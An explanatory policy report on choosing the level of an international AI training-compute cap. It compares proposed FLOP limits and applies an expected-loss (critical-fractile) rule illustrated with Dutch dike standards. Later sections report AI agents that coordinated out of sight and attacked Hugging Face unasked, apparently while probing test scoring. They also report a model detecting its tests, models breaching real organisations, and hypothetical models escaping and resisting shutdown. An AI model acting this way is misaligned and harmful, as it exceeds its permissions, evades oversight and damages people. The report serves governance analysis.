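# Weighing the losses from setting an international training-compute cap too low or too high

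## What a training-compute cap is and how its level can be wrong

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model, whatever the model turns out to do. An international cap would bind every country that joined. Its supporters want one because they believe that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a model safely. Several groups have published proposals, with levels that differ by a factor of a thousand.

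Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Computers adjust these numbers repeatedly, using large amounts of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The unit of that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

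Training compute is a proxy for the real concern, which is what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives three reasons to use it anyway. First, a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but learns what the model is capable of only after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Second, outsiders can check the figure, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can monitor. Third, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

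Training compute only loosely predicts capability, though. With better data and methods, a small training run can produce a more capable model than a larger one. Developers also use compute after the main phase of training, for post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) and inference (running the model to produce answers). Researchers understand much less about how this later compute affects capability.

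Governments first used compute thresholds to trigger reporting. Under the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and the European rules that followed, a developer who crosses the threshold comes under closer scrutiny but may continue. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended this use in 2024 and proposed correcting the level by testing models above the line and raising it if nothing dangerous turned up. That method fails under a cap, which prohibits training above the line and so leaves no models there to test. A cap set at the wrong level therefore produces little evidence of the mistake.

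### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a prohibited level of training compute. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the level ten times higher. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10^27 floating-point operations.

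For scale, the research group Epoch AI, whose figures Scher and colleagues use, estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The last column of the table shows how long 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, would take to reach each cap. It scales up a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format.

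| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Cap relative to gpt-oss-120B | Time to reach the cap on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | one fifth | about 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no level given | 2 times | a little over a day |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 200 times | about 4 months |
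| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 200 times | about 4 months |

Neither yardstick was the largest run of its time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its own limit as far below the frontier models of the day, and gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a conspicuously large run. There is too little public data on many of the biggest models to estimate their training compute confidently, so it is hard to say how much room a cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves above the largest runs to date. A cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves none, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025.

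The two proposals at 10^27 FLOP are also less alike than the table suggests, because Miotti and colleagues limit processing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, while Aguirre limits it to 10^20. Hardware would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower speed and just under four months at the higher one.

### The terms of the 10^24 agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a draft treaty. It is meant to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think may take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

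The draft lets anyone train a model without permission below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must notify the Coalition Technical Body (the treaty's expert staff) in advance and supply the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

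These are small runs by industry standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run at the cap costs around a million dollars. By simple proportion, a run at the start of the monitored band would cost around ten thousand dollars. University groups and small firms spend that much. The monitoring threshold should spare hobbyists, who would need to run 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, for roughly a week to reach it.

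The draft treats models that predate the agreement separately. People could keep using them, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, partly because many of their developers have released the weights (the trained parameters), which a treaty cannot recall. The draft counts any further training of these models as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, a developer could keep improving a powerful old model, and the cap on new models would have little effect.

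The technical body may also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General judges safe. Training runs under an exception could exceed 10^24 FLOP with supervision, as long as neither leading government objects.

Because the thresholds may be wrong, the power to revise them matters. The technical body proposes changes, and an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, can veto them. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government can therefore block any lasting revision, so a cap set much too low or too high would stay there for as long as one of them preferred it.

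Two other sets of rules support the cap. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") would have to be in a monitored facility. A 16-H100 cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a violator would have to secretly assemble a larger one, although Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could reliably find small hidden clusters. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous changes over time. It describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but unavoidable here.

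### The danger point and the two errors

The danger point is the smallest amount of training compute that would be enough, at some time before the cap is next revised, to train a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe. A cap above the danger point is too high because it lets somebody lawfully train a dangerous system, while a cap below it is too low because it forbids training that would have been safe.

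A cap that is too high leads to a catastrophe only if someone trains a dangerous system that the cap allows and that system then does harm. Setting the cap too low causes losses from the first day, because it stops developers from building useful models that would exceed the cap but fall short of the danger point. These losses grow the further the cap is below that point.

Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. AI developers can make forecasts using scaling laws, which Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020. These laws relate the FLOP used in the main training phase to cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why this does not yield a safe level for the cap. Loss has to be linked to real abilities, usually through benchmarks, which are notoriously poor guides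 to what a model can do outside the test. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data quality, but both are improving quickly. The forecasts might become much better if a halt froze both, but the parties have to set the first cap before then.

Existing models offer some evidence, but it quickly goes out of date. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its thresholds, it judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, which would put the danger point somewhere above them, but that they might be close to some dangerous capabilities. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, later gave a more worried assessment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm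 might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's judgement, and it is not an estimate of the danger point, because the world could recover from a loss of that size. But it makes it harder to assume that the danger point is far away.

Algorithmic progress lowers the danger point by improving methods so that developers can reach the same capability with less training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute required falls about threefold each year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the recent trend is much faster. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. At a steady threefold a year, progress would cover the whole gap between the strictest and loosest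 proposed caps in a little over six years.

A hypothetical case shows why the definition looks ahead to the next revision. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 FLOP to train with present methods, and the parties will review their cap in three years. If better methods cut that requirement 27-fold by then, the danger point is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 is then too high, even though it is ten times below the requirement on the day the parties sign. If restrictions on research instead work perfectly, the danger point stays at 10^26 and the same cap is too low. Choosing a level therefore involves a bet on how fast methods will improve and how well the parties can prevent that improvement.

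The proposed 10^24 FLOP cap has become less strict in this way. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and which they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. After more than a year of progress at the threefold rate, a developer training at the cap in December 2026 should be able to match DeepSeek-V3.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

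No international training-compute cap is in force, and no government or leading AI company has committed to one. There are only voluntary promises and a debate about "pacing", which in most versions means slowing the development of frontier AI without stopping it. An open letter of July 2026 addressed pacing, but it is not binding.

In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The same month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid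 AI tensions*. Talks could one day produce a cap, but so far they have not limited anyone's training.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched that commitment and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to 24chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, Amodei ranked a general international slowdown or pause as the hardest form of cooperation and thought it unlikely soon, because compliance is difficult to verify and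 some country might cheat. Even the commitment on evaluators may have weakened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, judged in early December that the companies were giving evaluators less than employee-like access.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined principles for American legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, these include an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic also postponed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei presented the company's own measures as experiments and did not promise to continue them. Meanwhile, the Bulgarian news report *Страх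 от загуба на контрол* noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models.

Diario TI reports that in the second essay Amodei would rather have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute, and that he gives no values for those thresholds. This approach avoids guessing how many FLOP make a model dangerous, but it brings back the timing problem that led others to use compute. To stop a training run because of what the model will be able to do, an agency has to predict those abilities, and Scher and colleagues, who would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, say that nobody can yet make such predictions with confidence. If the agency waits for test results instead, the model it is worried about will already exist.

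## Turning the choice of level into a calculation

Whoever sets a compute cap has to pick a number without knowing the level at which training becomes dangerous. The usual tool is an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the loss from each possible error by its probability and finds the cap that makes the sum smallest. Rules that only require developers to register their models hardly need one, since a badly placed registration threshold does little harm. But a cap restricts what people may do with a model, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats such restrictions as the rules that call for careful cost-benefit analysis and for criteria that regulators can change over time.

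The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges the losses from setting a cap too low or too high when it explains its limit of 10^24 FLOP, but it does not weigh them numerically. It argues by analogy that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake hard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its thresholds for misuse on expected harm, but they apply to dangerous capabilities rather than training compute, and experts have yet to estimate some of the inputs, especially for biological risks.

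### Writing the decision down

The loss from a cap has to be measured against a baseline. For choosing a level, the natural baseline is a cap set exactly at the danger point, in an otherwise identical agreement with the same members, inspections and limits on research. That cap would allow every safe model and no dangerous one. Any real cap does worse, and its loss is the difference. Harms that would happen at every cap level, such as crimes committed with existing models, cancel out. To decide whether to have a cap at all, the parties would have to compare the agreement with a world that has none.

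The time horizon runs to the next revision of the cap, and proposals differ on when that should be. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews, would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best needed. The interval matters because the danger point falls as methods improve, so a cap that must last three years has to allow for more progress than one that must last a year.

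The parties also have to decide whose losses count. A government might count only its own citizens, everyone alive, or future generations as well. The best cap depends only on the ratio between the two losses, so a country that counts a tenth of the world's lost benefits and a tenth of its losses from a catastrophe gets the same answer as one that counts everything. A country gets a different answer if it counts the catastrophe's losses worldwide but the lost benefits only at home. Counting people not yet born also changes the answer, because an irreversible catastrophe would affect all of them, while a few years under a cap that is too low would mostly delay benefits they could still enjoy.

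The last input is a probability distribution for the danger point, which gives the probability that the danger point lies below each possible cap. Powers of ten are the sensible scale because people are unsure of the danger point by factors rather than fixed amounts, so moving from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP counts as the same distance as moving from 10^26 to 10^27. Someone who thinks that there may be no dangerous training run before the next revision can put the probability of that above the largest run anyone could afford.

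### The critical-fractile rule

Suppose that the loss is a for each factor of ten by which the cap is too low, and b for each factor of ten by which it is too high. If the danger point is 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 results in a loss of 2a and a cap of 10^27 results in a loss of b.

Now imagine raising the cap by a small step. If the danger point lies above the cap, the step reduces the loss at the rate a. If it lies below, the step increases the loss at the rate b. Write F for the probability that the danger point lies below the cap. Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F) exceeds b × F, and the expected loss is smallest where the two are equal:

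F = a / (a + b)

This value of F, called the critical fractile, is the acceptable probability of setting the cap too high. It is one half if the two errors cause equal losses and one tenth if setting the cap too high causes nine times the loss of setting it too low.

The rule comes from inventory theory, where the question is how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. Edgeworth published an early version, about banknote reserves, in 1888, according to the teaching page *Newsvendor problem*. Arrow, Harris and Marschak developed a general treatment, *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), at a RAND Corporation logistics conference.

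For example, a baker might make loaves for 1 euro each, sell them for 4 euros, and throw away whatever is left in the evening. Each unsold loaf costs her 1 euro, and each loaf she is short costs her 3 euros in lost profit. She should therefore bake enough to satisfy every customer with a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%, which means running short about one day in four. If each disappointed customer also costs her 6 euros in future business, the probability rises to 9/(9+1), or 90%.

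Arrow and colleagues call this extra loss a depletion penalty and note that it can be very high. The parties to a cap guard against a high penalty by setting the cap lower, just as the baker does by baking more.

To see how the rule affects a cap, suppose the danger point, measured in powers of ten, follows a normal distribution (bell curve) with an invented mean of 27 and standard deviation of 1.5. The danger point is then equally likely to lie above or below 10^27 FLOP and has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10^25.5 and 10^28.5.

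| Cost of a factor of ten too high, relative to a factor of ten too low (b:a) | Probability of being too high that is worth accepting | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10^27 FLOP |
| 9 | 10% | 10^25.1 FLOP |
| 99 | 1% | 10^23.5 FLOP |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10^22.4 FLOP |

These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured the mean or the standard deviation. A different mean would change every row, and a different standard deviation would change every row except the first. With a ratio of 99, for example, a standard deviation of 1 would put the best cap at 10^24.7 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 would put it at 10^22.3. More uncertainty therefore lowers the best cap whenever setting it too high is worse than setting it too low.

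When b is much larger than a, only the lower end of the distribution matters. Two experts can disagree about whether the danger point is more likely to be near 10^28 or 10^31 FLOP and still recommend the same cap, if both think there is a 1% chance that it lies below 10^23.5. Unfortunately, people have the least basis for estimating the lower end.

Developers have already trained many models in this range without causing an irreversible catastrophe, so the parties might be inclined to rule out danger points there. If they ruled out every danger point below 10^26 FLOP, the best cap at a ratio of 99 would rise from 10^23.5 to just above 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times higher.

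But past runs only show what past methods could do. Better methods may make a much smaller run dangerous before the cap is next revised, and people may find more capable ways to use models that look harmless today. Safe runs are evidence that the danger point is higher than feared, so they should shift its probability distribution upwards without ruling out the low values.

The calculation can also be run backwards, from a chosen cap to the relative losses that would justify it. Some earlier writers on inventories had fixed an acceptable probability of running out. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such choice implies a view of how bad running out would be, and they recommended checking the probability and the penalty against each other. A negotiator who accepts the invented distribution and wants a cap of 10^26 FLOP is accepting a 25% chance that the cap is too high. That makes sense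 only if a cap ten times too high is about three times as bad as one ten times too low. If the negotiator thinks it is far worse, either the cap or the distribution has to change.

No cap brings the probability that someone trains superintelligence within the limit to zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes even its own limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts.

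### A fixed loss from catastrophe

If the loss is proportional to the size of the error in orders of magnitude, a cap a hundred times above the danger point is twice as bad as one ten times above it. That is hard to defend for an irreversible catastrophe, because once the cap lets somebody train a system that can cause one, raising the cap further adds little to the loss.

A better model assigns a fixed loss, *L*, whenever the cap is above the danger point. If the cap is too low, the loss is still *a* for each factor of ten below that point. The loss ratio is *L* divided by *a*.

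Raising the cap by a small step now has a different effect. The step still brings benefits at the rate a if the danger point lies above the cap, which has probability 1 − F. It adds the loss L only if the danger point lies within the step itself. If the danger point were lower, the old cap would already have been too high, and the calculation would already include L. Let f be the probability density at the cap, which is the probability per factor of ten. Gains and losses balance where L × f = a × (1 − F), or

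f / (1 − F) = a / L

The left-hand side is a hazard rate. It gives the risk, per factor of ten in compute, that the next small increase in the cap will cross the danger point, assuming the cap is still below it. The next table applies this condition to the same invented distribution.

| Loss ratio (L/a) | Best cap | Probability that this cap is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^24.8 FLOP | 7% |
| 100 | 10^23.2 FLOP | 0.5% |
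| 1,000 | 10^22.0 FLOP | 0.04% |

Arrow and colleagues also considered a fixed penalty. With roughly normal demand, they found that a penalty 100 times the marginal cost of stock corresponds to about a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty ten times that cost to about 5%. Their condition has f alone on the left-hand side because a shop pays for an extra unit of stock whatever the demand. In the cap model, by contrast, lowering the cap slightly gives up nothing if the danger point is below the new level.

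The fixed loss also makes it possible to calculate how a longer interval between revisions changes the best cap. Suppose L is 100a for a one-year cap, which puts the best cap at 10^23.2 FLOP. A three-year cap gives up three years of benefits, which cuts the loss ratio to about 33 and by itself would raise the best cap to 10^23.9 FLOP. But two more years of progress at threefold a year move the whole distribution down by a factor of nine, so the best three-year cap is about 10^22.9 FLOP. In this example, frequent reviews therefore let the parties start with a somewhat higher cap.

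The balance condition finds the best cap only if the hazard rate, f/(1 − F), rises as the cap rises. For a normal distribution it always does, so each step up is riskier than the one before, and at some point the next step isn't worth the risk. With other beliefs the hazard rate can fall. Suppose the parties think the danger point is either quite close or extremely far away. Once the cap is past the close region, the danger point is either already below it or far above it, so each further step adds less risk than the last. If one step is worth taking there, so are the steps after it. The cap that satisfies the condition is then worse than the caps just above and below it, and the best cap lies elsewhere, possibly at the lowest enforceable level, or the best choice may be no cap.

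In an extreme case, the danger point might be equally likely to be 10^25 or 10^35 FLOP. A cap just below 10^25 is never too high, but half the time it is ten factors of ten too low, for an expected loss of 5a. A cap just below 10^35 has an expected loss of half of L. If L is 100a, that is 50a, and the low cap is far better. If L is only 8a, it is 4a, and the high cap is better. A compromise at 10^30 is worse than either cap for both values of L. It carries the same risk of catastrophe as the high cap and also gives up some of the benefits.

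Splitting the difference between two negotiating positions can therefore be worse than adopting either. The parties should calculate the expected loss across the whole range of possible caps rather than rely on solving one equation. Arrow and colleagues gave a similar warning. They drew a demand curve for which two stock levels satisfied the balance condition but only one was best, and they allowed for cases where the best stock is zero. If L has no upper limit, a/L approaches zero and the condition calls for an ever lower cap.

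### How the Netherlands set the height of its dikes

The Netherlands has applied this type of calculation to a real protective limit, the height of its dikes. On 1 February 1953 a storm flood broke through the dikes in the southwest, killing more than 1,800 people and causing 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The government appointed a Delta Commission, whose advisers included the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) described how to find the best height for a dike.

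Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Statistical work had since suggested that flood heights had no practical upper limit. At Hook of Holland, measurements from 1888 to 1937 showed that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given level fell exponentially with height, halving roughly every 21 to 25 centimetres.

Van Dantzig assumed that the sea would cause no loss while it stayed below the dike's critical level. Above that level, it would destroy everything in the polder (the low land behind the dike), worth a fixed amount V. V corresponds to L. He weighed this loss against the cost of construction, a lump sum plus an amount k for each metre.

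If the present yearly chance of a flood is p, raising the dike by X metres reduces it to p × e^(−αX), where α describes how quickly high water levels become rarer. At an interest rate r, the sum needed to cover all expected future losses is p × V × e^(−αX) / r. Adding the construction cost and finding the minimum gives the best increase in height:

X = (1/α) × ln(α × p × V / (r × k))

This is the simplest version; van Dantzig later allowed for economic growth and the slow sinking of the land. Because V appears inside a logarithm, large changes in the value at stake produce modest changes in the dike's height. With his lowest value for α, doubling V adds about 27 centimetres.

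He did double V, to cover deaths and other losses without a market price. He had considered using what the state spent to save lives elsewhere, for instance by removing unguarded railway crossings, but those amounts varied too much to serve as a guide. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor.

Van Dantzig admitted that he knew the other inputs poorly and called them "the doubtful constants". When he gave each one its most unfavourable realistic value, the dike protecting Central Holland, then at 4.25 metres, had to rise to 6.73 metres. More moderate combinations gave about 6 metres. He also wondered whether expected loss was the right measure, since a society may not face enough comparable risks for the average to mean much. That doubt is more serious for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

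The legal standard that followed was weaker than van Dantzig's result. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, reports that in 1958 the authorities chose a design water level of 5 metres, which the sea should exceed no more than once in 10,000 years. In his final report in 1960, van Dantzig recommended 6 metres, with a frequency of once in 125,000 years, and expressed great disappointment at the official choice. One reason for the gap was the Commission's guess that real floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design height. Later research on weaknesses in the dikes strongly suggested the opposite.

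Historians of the decision disagree about how much the mathematics mattered. Eijgenraam thinks it was one of several arguments and not the main one, whereas *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017) gives it a major role.

Eijgenraam also found a mistake in the formula. Van Dantzig aimed for the same flood probability after every round of construction, but a growing economy puts more wealth behind the dike, so the probability should fall over time. Eijgenraam reran the calculation with what had happened since 1953. The economy had grown by about 3.8% a year, nearly twice as fast as van Dantzig assumed, and the sea had risen much more slowly than in his pessimistic case. These two errors roughly cancelled, so the best increase in height was 233 centimetres, close to van Dantzig's pessimistic figure of 248 and well above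 the 175 he had thought reasonable.

The method later saved the country about 7.8 billion euros, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014). A second Delta Committee had recommended making all the standards ten times stricter, but a new cost-benefit analysis found that higher standards were efficient in only three critical regions. The government accepted this result as a basis for legislation in 2012. The standards that took effect in 2017 apply to individual stretches of dike and permit a yearly chance of failure between 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000,000, depending on the stretch, according to the trade publication Dutch Water Sector. For 73 of these stretches, *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* found that the results of an adapted version of van Dantzig's method agreed well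 with the economic optima behind the new law.

The law combines cost-benefit analysis with a minimum level of protection for everybody. Minimising total cost alone can leave a thinly populated area poorly protected, because there is less to lose there. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook chapter, notes that economic optimisation is often not enough when lives are at risk. The Dutch government therefore decided that by 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* reports that most of the main flood defences do not yet meet the standards.

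### What the rule assumes

Both versions of the rule assume the probabilities are known. Van Dantzig had fifty years of tide measurements and still had to extrapolate far beyond them. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures among the reasons risk thresholds are hard to set.

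If the parties ask experts instead, the answer depends heavily on the most worried one. Suppose nine out of ten advisers see no chance that the danger point lies below 10^24 FLOP, and the tenth sees a 10% chance. The average is 1%, which is the probability worth accepting when b is 99 times a, so the tenth adviser has in effect set the best cap at 10^24 FLOP.

The rule also assumes that the parties can estimate the two losses separately and add them up, but the losses may be connected. If a low cap holds back AI safety research, it could make a later catastrophe more likely, and the loss from setting the cap too low would then include that added risk as well as the lost benefits. Treating a as constant is also a simplification, since the first factor of ten below the danger point may be worth much more or much less than the fourth.

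Full compliance is another assumption, because the cap limits the largest training run in the world only if nobody exceeds it in secret.

Finally, the rule assumes that developers train right up to the cap and that a cap set too high leads to catastrophe. But developers might stop earlier because of the cost, or train a dangerous system that never causes one. The parties can allow for this by multiplying L by the probability that a cap above the danger point would lead to catastrophe. If they put that probability at 10%, a loss ratio of 100 becomes 10, and the best cap in the invented example rises from 10^23.2 to 10^24.8 FLOP, about forty times higher.

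## Estimating what is lost if the cap is too high

A cap set above the danger point leads to catastrophe only if a developer trains a dangerous model within the limit, the model is then deployed or escapes, and nobody contains the harm. The expected loss is therefore the size of the harm, L, multiplied by the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. If the probabilities are 80%, 50% and 50%, the expected loss is 0.2L, and if all three are 90%, it is about 0.7L.

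### From a lawful training run to an irreversible loss

The chance that somebody trains a dangerous model depends partly on the cap, because more developers can afford a cheaper run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At that rate, a run at 10^27 FLOP would cost around a billion. If ten developers could afford a dangerous run, and each independently had a 5% chance of carrying one out, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%.

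Developers would also have reasons to try. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a dangerous model would be very capable, and that people would probably disagree about its risks. The danger might be least obvious in a model that automates AI research, which might do no harm itself but help somebody build a successor that does. Barnett, who works at MIRI, counts such models as catastrophically dangerous, along with models that somebody could modify into dangerous ones. This definition puts the danger point lower than one that counts only direct harm would.

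A careful developer might withhold a dangerous model, but only after recognising the danger. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, describes how hard it was to judge whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was dangerous in 2026. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Hackers could steal even an unreleased model, or the model could try to escape.

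Containing a dangerous model is much harder than preventing the run that produces it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to find and watch small clusters as well as large ones. Deletion does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how a government could prove to its rivals that every copy is gone. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies and intermediate versions on many chips.

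If a dangerous model could also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down, people might permanently lose control of it. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and thinks even these might fail.

A cap that is too high could allow a developer to train a dangerous model. Barnett classes the development or release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but weak enforcement and a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible. Lowering the cap afterwards would prevent the next dangerous run but would not recall the first model. If the cap is too low, the parties can raise it at the next review.

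The possible harms vary enormously in size. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented disaster from misuse, such as an attack with a new biological weapon. They see the irreversible risk in systems that could permanently disempower humanity, which would plausibly lead to extinction. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today and assign each life an invented value of $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. That is roughly ten thousand times the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei feared from a swarm of hacking agents. Counting future generations makes the loss larger still, and if it has no upper limit, the expected loss can be infinite.

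### The breaches of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 are relevant to the early links of this chain. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

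Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of these models had run on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

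The companies had trained all these models lawfully, and the breaches happened during testing. A dangerous model could therefore do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which suggests that a developer may be slow to notice. Estimates of the chance that a dangerous model is used or escapes should not assume that withholding the model reduces that chance to almost nothing.

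The incidents provide much less evidence about containment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working on a hacking test, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The reported damage was far from irreversible. Even if all five breaches count as successfully contained, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. A system able to resist its developers would also be harder to contain than any of the systems in these incidents. The breaches also don't show how many FLOP make a model dangerous.

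### How a fixed cap becomes too high

As methods improve, the compute needed to train a dangerous model can fall below a fixed cap. How long this takes depends on the rate of improvement, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

The threefold yearly rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The data cover only pre-training, the main phase of training.

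In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They measured how much the score rose with extra compute among models built by the same recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods, which they estimated improved sixfold a year. However, they had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

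The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was a 16-fold drop in required compute per year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. The author forecast a drop of about 20-fold for the following year.

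| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source | Stated uncertainty | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year (95% interval) | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 50 times a year | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | author's forecast: 2 to 200 times a year (80% interval) | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | same forecast | 0.6 years |

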